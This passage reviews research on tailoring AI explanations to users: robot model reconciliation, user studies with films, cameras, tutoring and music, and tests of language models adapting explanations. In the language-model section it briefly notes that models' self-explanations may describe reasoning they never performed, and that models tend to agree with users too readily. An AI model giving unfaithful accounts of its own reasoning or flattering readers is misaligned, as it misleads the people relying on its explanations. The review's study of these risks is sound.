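They present this as a proposal and report no user test, so it is unclear whether people would find the selected facts helpful. They also recognise that several facts may have no supporting evidence, that there may be more than one disagreement, and that users change their minds. The single star for not objecting is probably the weakest evidence, because the robot would give the same star whether the user approved of where it put the leftovers last week or didn't notice. With a new user, no fact would have any stars yet, so the robot would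 have to choose in some other way.

The proposal suits disagreements at home better than decisions that must be consistent. Spillner and colleagues point out that medical and legal uses may require the same explanation for everyone, or a complete account of the AI's reasoning. A bank that kept track of its earlier letters to an applicant could leave out facts it had already given, but an auditor would still need the full rule.

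### Coping with a wrong picture

A system that isn't sure what its user believes can choose an explanation that works for every kind of user it considers possible. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls this a conformant explanation. In the blocked-routes example, the robot would tell every user about both closures. Such an explanation gets longer as the possible users become more varied.

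Another option is to learn from earlier users. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) uses a model learned from people with similar knowledge, which works only if the new user resembles them. *Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) sorts users into types and infers each new user's type from their reactions. The system learns the types by collecting people's judgements of whether particular robot actions make sense after particular explanations, then grouping people who need similar explanations.

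The system starts with a probability that a new user belongs to each type. The user watches the robot and marks each action as expected or unexpected, and the system updates the probabilities after each step using Bayes' rule. Suppose two types are equally likely, and the robot picks up a first-aid kit without explanation. If 90% of one type and 10% of the other would find this unexpected, a user who marks it as unexpected has a 90% chance of belonging to the first type. The system can therefore withhold an explanation to learn a user's type, though this briefly confuses some users.

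The same process lets the system recover from a wrong guess. If it explains the first-aid kit to someone who was puzzled by a puddle, she will go on marking the puddle as unexpected, which will shift the probabilities towards the right type. In simulations of a rescue robot, Soni and colleagues compared the system with an ideal one that knew each user's type. They counted one point against a system for each message it sent and each time a user saw a puzzling action. The adaptive system scored about 0.9 points worse than the ideal, while a system that assumed there was only one type scored about 12 points worse.

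The researchers also tested the adaptive system on 40 people. They assigned each participant to one of five types and taught them the two false beliefs held by that type, for example that the robot gained nothing by refuelling and might break if it drove through a puddle. Half received personalised explanations, and half received conformant ones that would satisfy all five types.

| Average result | Conformant | Personalised | p |
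|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 120.5 seconds | 100.9 seconds | 0.04 |
| Actions still unexpected at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.032 |
| Quiz score (out of 4) | 2.60 | 3.45 | 0.024 |

Participants given personalised explanations finished sooner and remembered more of the corrected facts. The conditions favoured personalisation, though, because every participant had learned a set of mistakes already on the system's list. Real users may combine mistakes from several types or make mistakes that nobody has listed. The conformant explanations also covered up to ten false beliefs instead of two, so their length may have caused part of the difference.

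A system can also learn what a user needs through conversation, rather than assigning her to a fixed type. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot knows its user's mental model, because describing all of it would burden the user. Instead, a language model predicts from her question where her beliefs differ from the robot's. The robot may also be wrong, so *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which each side can correct the other, since neither is likely to start with a complete picture of the task.

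But some explanations have to be ready before any conversation can take place. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) deals with reports for the next worker on a job, who may not have been chosen yet and can't answer questions in advance. It concentrates on describing the state of the task accurately rather than on modeling the reader. A bank writing to a refused applicant knows more about its reader, because it has her file and any earlier letters, but it can't watch her read. If she replies, that may be its best chance to find out what the letter failed to explain.

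## Do personalised explanations work better than one explanation for everyone?

Estimating what each reader needs takes work and often personal data, so tailoring is worthwhile only if it helps readers more than one good explanation for everyone would. Few experiments have tested whether it does. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, knew of only two earlier projects that had built and tested personalised explanations of an AI's behaviour. Their count omits the robot experiments by Soni and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues.

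### What a fair test needs

Suppose a bank replaces its generic refusal letter with two new ones, one for applicants who know how it calculates debt ratios and one for those who don't. Applicants understand the new letters better, but that may be because the bank spent weeks on them and made them clearer for everyone. To test whether the tailoring helped, the bank also has to send some applicants the letter meant for the other group. The table shows average scores on a test of understanding for three invented outcomes.

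| Outcome | Right letter | Generic letter | Wrong letter | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 65 | 55 | The fit matters, and tailoring beats the generic letter |
| B | 75 | 65 | 75 | The new letters are better, but not because they fit |
| C | 65 | 65 | 55 | The wrong letter does harm, and the right one is no better than the generic one |

In outcome B, the bank should send everyone whichever new letter scores higher overall. Without the mismatched letters, it couldn't tell outcome B from outcome A.

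The letters also need to be equally well written and about equally long, unlike the explanations in the rescue-robot experiment by Soni and colleagues. And the bank has to measure understanding or decisions as well as satisfaction.

An experiment led by M. Kim, which Bahel and colleagues describe, meets part of this standard. It used a simulated AI system that helps people manage a speech impairment. Patients and clinicians saw a less detailed explanation and a more detailed one. Patients preferred less detail and clinicians preferred more. Tailoring requires this kind of crossover, but here it was only in what people liked, and they might not have understood or decided better with the version they preferred.

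A personalising system can also fail because its information about the user is wrong, even if a well-fitted explanation would have helped. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore recommend testing the parts of such a system separately. In their own experiments, participants entered their preferences directly, so incorrect inferences about those preferences could not explain a poor result.

### Films and cameras

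Tintarev and Masthoff wanted to know whether personalised descriptions help people judge products accurately. They used the before-and-after ratings of Bilgic and Mooney:

1. The participant reads an explanation and predicts how much she will like the item, from 1 to 7.
2. She tries the item, or reads reviews of it as a substitute.
3. She rates it again.

An explanation is more effective when the user's later rating is closer to the one she expected to give. If she expects to give a camera 6 and later gives it 4, the explanation was off by two points. The researchers averaged the sizes of these changes and ignored their direction, because otherwise a film that a user overrated by two points would cancel out one that she underrated by two.

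They ran four experiments with university staff and students, and randomly gave each participant one of three kinds of explanation.

| Kind | Films | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity only | Whether the film is near the top of the Internet Movie Database | A bar chart of good, OK and bad reviews |
| Generic features | The film's genres and one other feature | The camera's type, brand and price |
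| Personalised features | Whether the genres suit the participant, and the feature she cares about most, such as a favourite actor | The three features she cares about most, such as zoom or weight |

The program chose items at random from a fixed set, so participants judged some films and cameras that didn't suit them. In the first three experiments, they read Amazon reviews instead of trying the item. In the fourth, they watched up to three short films. The next table compares the generic features with the personalised ones. The number of participants includes those who saw only popularity information.

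| Experiment | Participants | Change in rating, generic and personalised | Satisfaction out of 7, generic and personalised | No opinion before trying, generic and personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first | 46 | 1.14 and 1.40 | 2.50 and 3.09 | 7.2% and 3.1% |
| Films, second | 33 | 0.96 and 1.33 | 2.72 and 3.31 | 4.3% and 15.2% |
| Cameras | 47 | 1.14 and 1.88 | 2.38 and 3.27 | 16.7% and 1.6% |
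| Short films, watched | 48 | 1.78 and 1.69 | 3.51 and 3.21 | 7.0% and 11.4% |

In the first three experiments, people liked the personalised explanations better but predicted their own later ratings less accurately. The loss of accuracy was statistically significant only for cameras, and the gain in satisfaction only for cameras and in the first film experiment. In the fourth experiment, both differences were small and in the opposite direction. Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that personalisation was clearly detrimental in most cases, but this is too strong for films. They expected personalisation to improve accuracy and never found that it did. People also didn't like the personalised explanations much, as every average satisfaction score was below the midpoint of the scale.

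The camera experiment was the fairest comparison of the four. Both kinds of explanation listed three features, and neither said whether a feature was good or bad for the participant. The first film experiment was less fair because even its "generic" explanations told people whether the film belonged to a genre they liked. The researchers corrected this in the second film experiment.

Missing ratings complicate even the camera result. Participants could decline to rate a camera if they had no opinion, and those who saw generic features did so ten times as often as those who saw personalised ones. The averages leave these cases out, which makes the generic explanations look better. Someone who chooses the middle of the scale can be wrong by at most three points. If each missing rating had been wrong by that much, the average error would have been, by a rough calculation, 1.45 points with generic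 features and 1.90 with personalised ones. If each had been wrong by the full six points, both averages would have been about 1.95. The generic explanations therefore did better unless every missing rating is assumed to have had the maximum error.

Personalised explanations seem to have helped people form an opinion about a camera without making that opinion accurate. Tintarev and Masthoff offer several reasons for the poor results:

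- **Favourites can mislead.** Someone may expect to love a film because her favourite actor is in it, then find that he has a small part. Actors' performances also vary from film to film.
- **People may not know what they need.** The features that participants called important may not have been the ones that would have helped them judge.
- **The reviews were one-sided.** Of 370 ratings of the cameras on Amazon, 326 were good, so participants' second ratings may have reflected the reviewers' enthusiasm.
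- **Some details meant nothing.** Few participants recognised the actors and directors of the short films. For cartoons, the explanation named the person who provided the voice rather than the character.

The second reason could apply well beyond cameras. In the personalised group, only 8% of participants' choices matched the combination of type, brand and price, yet people who saw that combination made better predictions. The researchers had picked it after asking 11 university staff and photography club members what matters in a camera. Those people's knowledge of cameras may have been a better guide to what the explanation should include than participants' own choices.

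The measure may also have been biased against personalised explanations, because cautious ratings are rarely far wrong. In the fourth experiment, the popularity-only explanations scored best, with an average change of 1.09 points. But they left people with no opinion 28.9% of the time, and many of the ratings that people did give were exactly 4. If someone's true ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 7, predicting 4 every time will be off by 1.7 points on average, while guessing at random will be off by 2.3, even though neither method uses any information about the films. An explanation that gives people strong expectations can therefore score worse than one that tells them almost nothing. Correlating the two ratings would reveal this problem, because someone who always predicts 4 shows no correlation.

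The fourth experiment did show that a short explanation is useful. When participants knew only a film's title, they had no opinion 35.6% of the time. After they read any of the three explanations, the figure fell to 15.9%.

### Hints for students

A tutoring program offers a better measure of performance, because students can take a test before and after using it. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) studied a program that teaches a method for solving constraint satisfaction problems. In these problems, such as drawing up a timetable, every item needs a value that breaks no rule. The program compares each student's clicks with those of 110 earlier students. If the clicks resemble those of students who learned little, it gives the student a hint, such as to pause longer after a certain step.

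The researchers added explanations of these hints. A student could click a button to read up to six pages of text and diagrams on why she had received the hint and how the program had chosen it. Of 72 students, 25 did well enough never to receive a hint. Of the other 47, 17 used a version without explanations and 30 had access to them. Of those 30, 24 opened the explanations.

The 24 people who read explanations trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and were more willing to have them again. But they did not learn significantly more than the 17 without explanations. On average they achieved 49% of the possible improvement, compared with 45% (p = 0.7).

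Conati and colleagues then checked whether the effect on learning depended on any of 11 characteristics, including reading ability, need for cognition and the Big Five personality traits. The one statistically significant result was for conscientiousness (p = 0.035). Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations than without, while more conscientious students tended to learn less with them. The researchers suggest that conscientious students follow hints even without an explanation, while others need to be given a reason to follow them.

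This apparent crossover could be due to chance, since 11 independent tests have about a 43% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The comparison also excluded the six students who ignored the explanations, but had no way to exclude similar students from the other group. And because the alternative was no explanation, a designer could at most use the result to decide which students should have hints explained to them, not which explanation to use.

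Two other traits affected how students reacted. Those with a high need for cognition spent longer looking at the explanations. Good readers found the hints less confusing when they had explanations, while weaker readers found them more confusing, probably because the pages contained so much text. An obvious adjustment is to give weaker readers less text and more pictures. It is unclear whether good readers would want the longer version if a shorter one were available.

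Building on these results, Bahel and colleagues reasoned that students low in both conscientiousness and need for cognition would benefit from the explanations but wouldn't open them. They therefore changed how the program delivered the explanations but not their content. The first page now opened automatically beside the hint. If a student tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds, the program displayed a message about why it was worth reading, with a prompt to confirm.

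The researchers recruited only students who scored below the median on both traits. They excluded three students who received no hints, which left 20 who used the redesigned version and 16 who used the original.

| Result | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Students who read beyond the first page | 3 of 16 | 14 of 20 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
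| Share of possible improvement achieved | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The differences in looking time and learning were highly significant. Students with the redesigned version also said they had a better general understanding of why they received hints, although nobody tested this. They rated the explanations somewhat lower, especially for confusion and distraction, but these differences were not significant. The box probably contributed little, since seven of the ten students who saw it closed the explanation anyway.

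An improvement in learning of 2.88 standard deviations deserves some suspicion. It is more than five times the benefit that novices got from strong support in the meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues. It is so large partly because the other group did badly. Those students achieved only 20% of the possible improvement, less than half of what students in the earlier study achieved with no explanations.

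It is also unclear whether students learned more because they read more. Across both groups, time spent on explanations correlated with learning (0.5). But students with the redesigned version both spent longer on the explanations and learned more, which would produce a correlation even if reading had no effect. The two students who spent the longest on the original explanations learned very little.

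Neither study shows whether a design suits these students in particular or would be better for anyone. Bahel and colleagues gave the redesigned version only to students low in both traits, so its effect on other students is unknown. Some of its advantages have nothing to do with personality. Three of the nine students who never opened the original explanations had not noticed the button, and an explanation that opens by itself would solve that problem for anybody. The best reason to withhold the new version from conscientious students is the earlier study's shaky finding that they seemed to learn less with explanations. The missing test was a comparison of the two versions among conscientious students, with half given each. If they too had learned more from the redesigned version, the program could use it for everyone.

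If only some students benefit, the program has to identify them. So far the researchers have used questionnaires to do this. *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, by Conati, Verbert and colleagues, describes preliminary work in which a classifier identified conscientiousness from students' clicks with 85% accuracy after about two minutes. Need for cognition was harder to identify. In a music recommender, a classifier using eye movements reached 67% accuracy, and only after most of the session, when there was little left to personalise.

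Bahel and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Hostetter and colleagues with a tutor for probability problems. The tutor made suggestions, such as solving the next problem alone, and gave a one-sentence reason that depended on whether the student mainly wanted to learn or to finish quickly. These personalised explanations improved learning, which suggests that tailoring to a student's goal may be as useful as tailoring to her personality.

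### Music recommendations

Outside education, researchers have more often asked which explanations people prefer. In *Knowing me, knowing you*, Millecamp, Conati and Verbert (2022) designed explanations for a music recommender around three traits: need for cognition, openness and musical sophistication (roughly, how much someone knows about music). The explanations appeared either with each song or only after a click. Some were a sentence about how well the song matched the listener's taste, and others added charts.

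Listeners with little musical sophistication preferred the sentence alone, while those low in openness preferred the version with charts. These results conflict for a listener who is low in both, so a system's designers would need to know which trait matters more. Such conflicts will arise more often as a system takes more traits into account.

Effects of personality can also depend on a study's design. In an earlier experiment described by Conati and colleagues, 71 people made playlists with and without access to explanations, which they had to click to see. People with a low need for cognition were more confident in their playlists when they had explanations. Conati and colleagues report that this effect disappeared in a follow-up study where the explanations were always visible. Openness and musical sophistication had effects instead.

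Need for cognition may have mattered because it affected who clicked to see the explanation. If so, showing everyone the explanation removes the need to personalise for that trait. The first experiment also used listeners' confidence in their playlists as a measure of performance, but people can be confident in a playlist they will soon tire of.

### Pictures or words

*Visual or Textual* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether the best explanation format depends on the person. The study used a system that recommends videos and articles to students based on the concepts they say they haven't understood. One version explained each recommendation with coloured bands, bar charts and a word cloud, and the other gave the same information in sentences. All 54 participants tried and rated both versions.

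| Rating | Text | Visual | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (out of 5) | 3.85 | 3.98 | 0.378 |
| Transparency (out of 5) | 3.85 | 3.94 | 0.426 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 5.28 | 5.64 | 0.007 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.01 | 4.21 | 0.014 |

Forty-six people preferred the visual version and six preferred text. Several said the visual version was quicker to take in. But 11 people favoured text when asked about trust, and one of them said it meant not having to guess what a chart meant.

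The researchers measured ten characteristics, including the Big Five traits, need for cognition, familiarity with charts and technical expertise. With four ratings for each, there were 40 possible interactions. Four were significant, where chance alone would produce about two, though the researchers report that their results remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. For example, more conscientious people trusted the system more when they saw the visual version, while the format made no difference to the least conscientious people.

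In all four interactions, the visual version's advantage shrank or vanished for some people, but no group did better with text. Ain and colleagues therefore conclude that a simple visual explanation would probably suit most users, and that choosing formats by personality may not be necessary. Their experiment could have missed a small advantage for text in some group, because they chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized difference between the formats.

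Apart from format, the two versions also differed in what they showed at once. The visual version immediately displayed how closely each video matched the student's concepts, whereas the text version hid the figures behind a button. Some participants praised the visual version for this reason. Part of its advantage may therefore come from showing the explanation without a click, as in the tutoring program.

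Ain and colleagues overstate their results when they write that visual explanations led to more "appropriate trust" and faster decisions. They measured trust with a questionnaire, did not vary whether the recommendations were right, and did not time anyone. People may well not perform best with the explanations they prefer. Ain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Szymanski and colleagues in which people preferred visual explanations but those without expertise performed better with text. Conati and colleagues mention a similar result by Tsai and Brusilovsky, whose participants preferred visual explanations that were not always the most effective.

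### Why the results differ

The table brings these experiments together. For the two studies that did not personalise anything, it gives what the researchers varied.

| Study | What researchers tailored or varied | Comparison | Sample | Effect on liking | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tintarev and Masthoff, films with reviews | Features mentioned | Generic features | 46 and 33 | Higher, but significant in only one experiment | Slightly less accurate predictions, not significant |
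| Tintarev and Masthoff, cameras | Features mentioned | Generic features | 47 | Higher | Less accurate predictions |
| Tintarev and Masthoff, short films | Features mentioned | Generic features | 48 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Conati and colleagues | Access to explanations (not personalised) | No explanations | 41 | Higher trust and perceived helpfulness | No average gain, and a possible gain for less conscientious students |
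| Bahel and colleagues | Delivery, for students low in two traits | Original delivery | 36 | Slightly lower, not significant | Much more learning |
| Millecamp and colleagues | Delivery and amount of detail | Other versions of the explanation | Listeners with low and high levels of three traits | Some preferences varied with traits | The study concerned preferences |
| Ain and colleagues | Format (not personalised) | Same information as text | 54 | Higher for visual explanations, whatever the trait | Not measured |

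In the two clearest cases, people performed worse with the explanations they liked more. Camera shoppers preferred personalised explanations but made worse predictions with them, while students learned more from a version that they found, if anything, more annoying. If the researchers had asked only about satisfaction, they would have recommended the less effective explanation both times.

The personalised explanations were also compared with baselines of different quality. For cameras, the generic version listed the features that people who knew about photography considered most important, so it was hard to improve on. In the tutoring program, most students never opened the baseline explanation, so almost any change that put it in front of them might have helped.

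The studies also based their tailoring on different information. The camera program relied on what shoppers said about which features mattered to them. The tutoring researchers started from their observation that some students were not reading the explanations. The robot experiments by Soni and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues started from users' mistakes, and there too the personalised groups scored better on tests of what they had learned. Shoppers can misjudge which facts would help them choose a camera, but a system that finds and corrects users' mistakes doesn't depend on their judgement of what they need.

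Personalisation also had more room to help in some tasks than in others. A sentence about actors is limited evidence of whether a film is good, however well it suits the reader. The students had hours to study a method that most of them had not yet mastered, and they could act on each hint immediately. A bank's refusal letter could resemble either case. If the bank asks an applicant which of its 200 inputs she would like to read about, it treats her like the camera shoppers. But if it notices from her reply that she has confused her debts with her monthly repayments, it can correct a mistake that would otherwise lead to a second refusal.

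## How well do language models adapt explanations to the person asking?

A bank with thousands of confused applicants can't have a loan officer write to each of them at length, but it could use a language model. The language model might reword an explanation of the bank's credit model, such as a list of SHAP values, or explain a subject, such as how lenders calculate debt ratios. If the bank lets a language model decide on the loans, it might explain its own decisions.

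A fluent, well-fitted text can be wrong in any of the three cases, but some errors are easier to catch. The bank can compare a reworded explanation with the original scores, although Truss and colleagues point out that the scores themselves may misrepresent the credit model. It can check an account of debt ratios against a textbook. When a model explains itself, there may be nothing to check the text against. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that the fluent reasons a model gives may not reflect the computations that produced its output, so an applicant could receive a letter that suits her but describes computations the model never performed.

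### Rewording another model's explanation

In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) built a system that explains work plans for teams of robots and people. In one of their two scenarios, three robots and a human worker share tasks on a building site, and a planning program searches for schedules that are cheap and likely to succeed. A language model then explains the plan to an AI expert, someone in finance or administration, or a non-expert.

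The system names the reader's profile in the prompt and fills in three blanks.

| Blank | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | A long answer, or a short summary |
| Tone | Technical and formal, or casual and simple |
| Format | A step-by-step list, a single paragraph, or bullet points |

To choose between the options, it gives each one a score:

score = 5 + 15 × κ × *r*^0.88

Here *r* is the estimated chance that readers with this profile will accept an explanation written that way, calculated as (acceptances + 1) / (total responses + 2). The factor κ is 1 if the option suits the reader's current attention and understanding, 0.75 if it partly does, and 0.5 if it doesn't. Since the system can't observe a reader's state of mind, it averages over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities.

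In a demonstration, AI experts had accepted 29 explanations in paragraph form and rejected eight, which gives an *r* of 0.77 and a score of 16.9 if paragraphs suit the reader's state. After more feedback, they had accepted 34 and rejected 57, so the score fell to 11.3 and the system switched to lists. Late in the day, when the expert's attention was probably lower, it switched again to a short version with bullet points. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works as designed, but the researchers assumed that another program could estimate attention and did not build one.

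This system mainly adapts how it presents a plan, whereas the robot planners compare their own map with the user's. Every prompt includes a request for a summary of the actions, the trade-off between cost and success, and the details of the best plan. A manager who wrongly believes that the robots can do the electrical work might get a shorter or friendlier text that doesn't correct her mistake. Learning from acceptances also rewards whatever readers like, which is risky with language models that already agree with people too readily.

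Vázquez and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the tailoring. Five academics with a background in computer science read 72 explanations and guessed which of three profiles each was for. They were right 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for a similar farming scenario, compared with 33% for random guessing. In the farming scenario, they recognised 90% of the explanations for AI experts but only 23.3% of those for non-experts. The researchers suggest that technical terms in the plans, such as "Pareto optimality", made many explanations seem meant for experts.

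The test was harder than real use would be, because the 72 texts covered every combination of profile, detail, tone and format. Half of the explanations "for non-experts" came from prompts that also specified a technical tone. The results measure how much difference naming the profile makes, rather than how well the full system adapts. The judges only guessed the intended reader, so the test can't show whether any reader understood the plan better.

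In a separate study, 32 people rated an explanation chosen for their profile, picked the settings they preferred, and rated a second version. For the building site, the 15 AI experts raised 21 of their 45 ratings and lowered 10. The 13 non-experts raised 16 of 39 and lowered 13, while the four finance and management experts raised 3 of 12 and lowered 7. Most participants said the second version helped them understand the plan. No comparison group received a second explanation without choosing the settings, so some of the improvement may come from reading about the same plan twice or from being asked what they preferred.

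The settings did not always have the intended effect either. Of the 19 people who received a "high detail" explanation of the building plan, 12 described it as a summary. People who ask for more detail may therefore still find the explanation short, because "detailed" has no fixed meaning.

Truss and colleagues tested a simpler use of language models, in which everyone received the same text beside a chart. Perceived understanding and trust rose on average. The gains varied somewhat among the seven charts, but the differences were not statistically significant. On a five-point scale, perceived understanding rose by 0.19 points for highlighted words in a biography and by 0.53 for a coloured heat map of a circuit board. Without the text, participants had found the heat map much harder to understand than the highlighted words.

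Prior experience also mattered. People who rarely used explanation tools gained more perceived understanding and trust from the text than frequent users did, but people who often used AI in everyday life gained more trust than those who didn't. A single question about experience with AI would mix up these two kinds of experience, and it is already a poor guide to what people know. Participants' answers may also be unreliable, since 59% said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which seems high for a general online sample. Some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

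These differences give the bank little reason to show the text only to beginners. Truss and colleagues report that the text had a positive effect at all levels of experience with explanation tools. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that was not statistically significant, and experienced users can skip it.

The extra trust may not have come from understanding the charts. The language model was prompted to mention any accuracy improvements from the original studies, and the text beside the heat map ended with the finding that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That gave readers a reason to trust the system even if they learned nothing about the colours. The gains were slightly larger in an earlier test with 63 people and texts by the older model GPT-4o, so a newer model did not obviously make people feel that they understood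 more.

### Letting people ask questions

A conversation lets people choose what to hear about, which could make tailoring unnecessary. Truss and colleagues cite an earlier system, TalkToModel, that let users question a model in ordinary language and improved their performance on objective tasks. But they point out that such systems assume people know what to ask. For example, an applicant who has confused her debts with her monthly repayments won't ask about the difference.

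Two studies from Delft University of Technology compared conversational interfaces to dashboards that offered the same kinds of explanation. Participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In the conversation, they could ask for the most important features, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, or the prediction for a different applicant.

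*Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023) reports the first study, which had 245 participants. Its conversation followed fixed rules and did not use a language model, though one version was personalised. People who received explanations trusted and relied on the AI more than people who received none, and they clearly over-relied on it. Understanding, trust and reliance did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the conversation.

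*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a larger study of 306 people that added a language model. Participants could type their own questions, and the model based its answers on the output of the explanation methods. Compared with the dashboard, conversation brought limited improvements in understanding and trust. People over-relied on the AI with both interfaces, and the language model made this worse. The two studies share a task, a research group and much of their design, and the larger sample may include the smaller one, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

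He and colleagues suggest that both interfaces created an illusion of explanatory depth, the same overconfidence that Kölmel and colleagues suspected among people with fixed settings. This would explain why people followed wrong advice, but they might also have followed it because a well-written answer sounds authoritative, or because they stopped checking once they got a reply to their question.

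To test for an illusion of understanding, researchers could check whether conversation widens the gap between perceived and actual understanding. If a chat raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.5 to 4.2 out of five but left their test scores at 60%, it would have inflated their perceived understanding. If their scores also rose to 75%, the extra confidence might be justified. The Delft results are strong evidence of over-reliance, which the researchers observed in people's decisions, but weaker evidence of the illusion they propose as the cause.

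### Explaining a subject at the right level

In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can explain the same thing to people with different levels of education. For each of 13,392 questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, they asked models for explanations suited to adults who had finished elementary school, high school or graduate school. The prompts stated the education level, so the models didn't have to work out who was asking.

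In the first of two studies with people, participants acted as educators and guessed the intended education level of explanations that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote for 400 questions. The majority of three guesses matched the intended level about half the time, and most explanations seemed suited to high school. Two of the researchers had also searched the web for explanations at each level for 40 questions, and participants placed 79% of these correctly. Style may partly explain why the web explanations were easier to place, because the graduate ones came from journals and research papers and the elementary ones from an online forum for simple answers.

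The researchers also ran automatic readability tests on the whole collection. GPT-4 wrote longer texts with rarer words for more educated readers, averaging 4.6 sentences for elementary school and 8.5 for graduate school. But the difficulty of explanations for different levels overlapped heavily. By a rough calculation from the published averages, a randomly chosen elementary explanation would be harder to read than a randomly chosen high-school one about a third of the time. Two of the three other models showed a similar pattern, while the third, a small version of DeepSeek R1, hardly changed its reading level. The tests measure words and sentences, so they can't show whether an explanation assumed knowledge its reader lacked.

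The second human study tested that more directly. Adults with different levels of education read explanations for 40 questions and said whether each explanation introduced a new concept and, if so, whether they could connect it to something they already knew. An explanation counted as informative only if both answers were yes. Participants who learned nothing new then saw an explanation one level higher, and those who couldn't make the connection saw one a level lower.

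The explanations from the web were about 20% more informative on average than GPT-4's. Among people with graduate degrees in physics, GPT-4's explanations were both informative and at the intended level for only 19% of questions, even though the researchers used only explanations that people in the first study had placed at the right level. Apparently, an explanation can seem to be at graduate level without teaching a graduate anything new.

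A person's highest degree is also a crude guide to what they know. A physicist may need a beginner's explanation of why countries have flags. The researchers had also removed highly specialised questions, which may have left experts with little to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because the web texts did better on the same questions. Participants judged for themselves whether they had learned something and were not tested. The model studied is also now more than three years old.

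Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KnowSim*, tested newer models in conversation. Most of their evidence comes from simulated users, so it matters how the simulation works. For each question, a language model lists the concepts a person needs in order to understand the answer, and which ones depend on others. A simulated user is unaware of each concept, struggling with it, partly understands it, or knows it well. After every reply by the assistant, another language model judges which concepts the reply explained properly, and fixed rules update the user's knowledge:

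1. A proper explanation moves a concept up one step. A passing mention can only move it from unaware to struggling.
2. A user can't get beyond struggling with a concept until she at least partly understands the ones it depends on.
3. Too much information at once slows learning. Each concept in the reply adds to the load, from 0.35 if she knows it well to 1.75 if she is unaware of it. If the load *L* exceeds her capacity *C*, each step shrinks to 1 ÷ (1 + ((*L* − *C*) ÷ *C*)²) of its normal size.

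One maths problem, about arranging lamps, involves 14 concepts, and the user's capacity is set at 8. A reply that mentions eight concepts new to her creates a load of 14, and she makes only 64% of the normal progress. If she already knows all eight, the load is 2.8, which is within her capacity, but she learns nothing.

Lee and colleagues checked the simulation against 705 conversations between AI assistants and 235 people, grouped by a knowledge test. The assistants differed in either their underlying model or their instructions (for example, to adapt, explain everything or ask guiding questions). When people's results were clearly better with one assistant than another, the simulation ranked the same assistant higher 73% of the time for maths and 74% for expert questions in other fields. It agreed in 23 of 25 comparisons for novices, but did no better than chance for people with intermediate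 knowledge of maths.

The researchers then had nine language models teach simulated users. With novices, 65% of the concepts the assistants explained were wasted, either because the user lacked the background (37%) or because the reply contained too much at once (28%). With advanced users, 89% of the explained concepts were ones they already knew well. The 89% figure probably overstates the problem, because advanced users start out knowing most of the concepts and an assistant often has to mention something familiar to connect it to something new. The simulated users also worked through more of each topic than real people, who skipped what they found irrelevant.

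Lee and colleagues conclude that the best model depends on the user's knowledge. The table shows the four models with the highest average rank for novices across four measures: knowledge gain (the number of steps that users moved up), overload, how well the content fitted the user, and a quality rating by a language model.

| Model | Gain, novices | Gain, advanced | Average rank, novices | Average rank, advanced |
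|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 15.1 | 0.5 | 3.25 | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 0.6 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2 | 0.7 | 3.25 | 1.75 |

Novices gained the most knowledge from DeepSeek V4 and advanced users gained the most from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but giving each group its best model would add very little. With equal numbers of novices and advanced users, the average gain would be 8.0 steps if everyone used DeepSeek V4 and 8.1 if each group used its best model. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best average rank for advanced users and ties for the best for novices, so a company could reasonably choose it for both.

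In the maths sessions with real people, 123 participants took tests before and after talking to the assistant. Those who rated the conversation more highly tended to learn less (a correlation of −0.27). Those who said that the explanations fitted their level also tended to learn slightly less (−0.19), and this link was stronger among novices (−0.32). Perhaps an explanation feels well fitted when it demands little effort. These are correlations, and people improved only slightly on the tests, so the results don't prove that comfortable explanations hinder learning. But they suggest that a company can't find out whether its assistant adapts well by asking users.

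### Explaining itself

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should actively teach people how they work. The authors, who are at Google DeepMind, contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers open up a model and study its parts. Agentic interpretability has three features:

- The model takes the initiative, for example by clearing up a confusion that the user hasn't mentioned.
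- Understanding develops over several turns of conversation.
- The model builds a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help her build a better picture of the model.

Kim and colleagues argue that without a picture of the user, a model would have to guess what she needs or tell her far too much, and she would have to keep reminding it what she doesn't know. This picture could be explicit, such as an organised record of what she has said she understands, or it could just be the model's use of earlier parts of the conversation.

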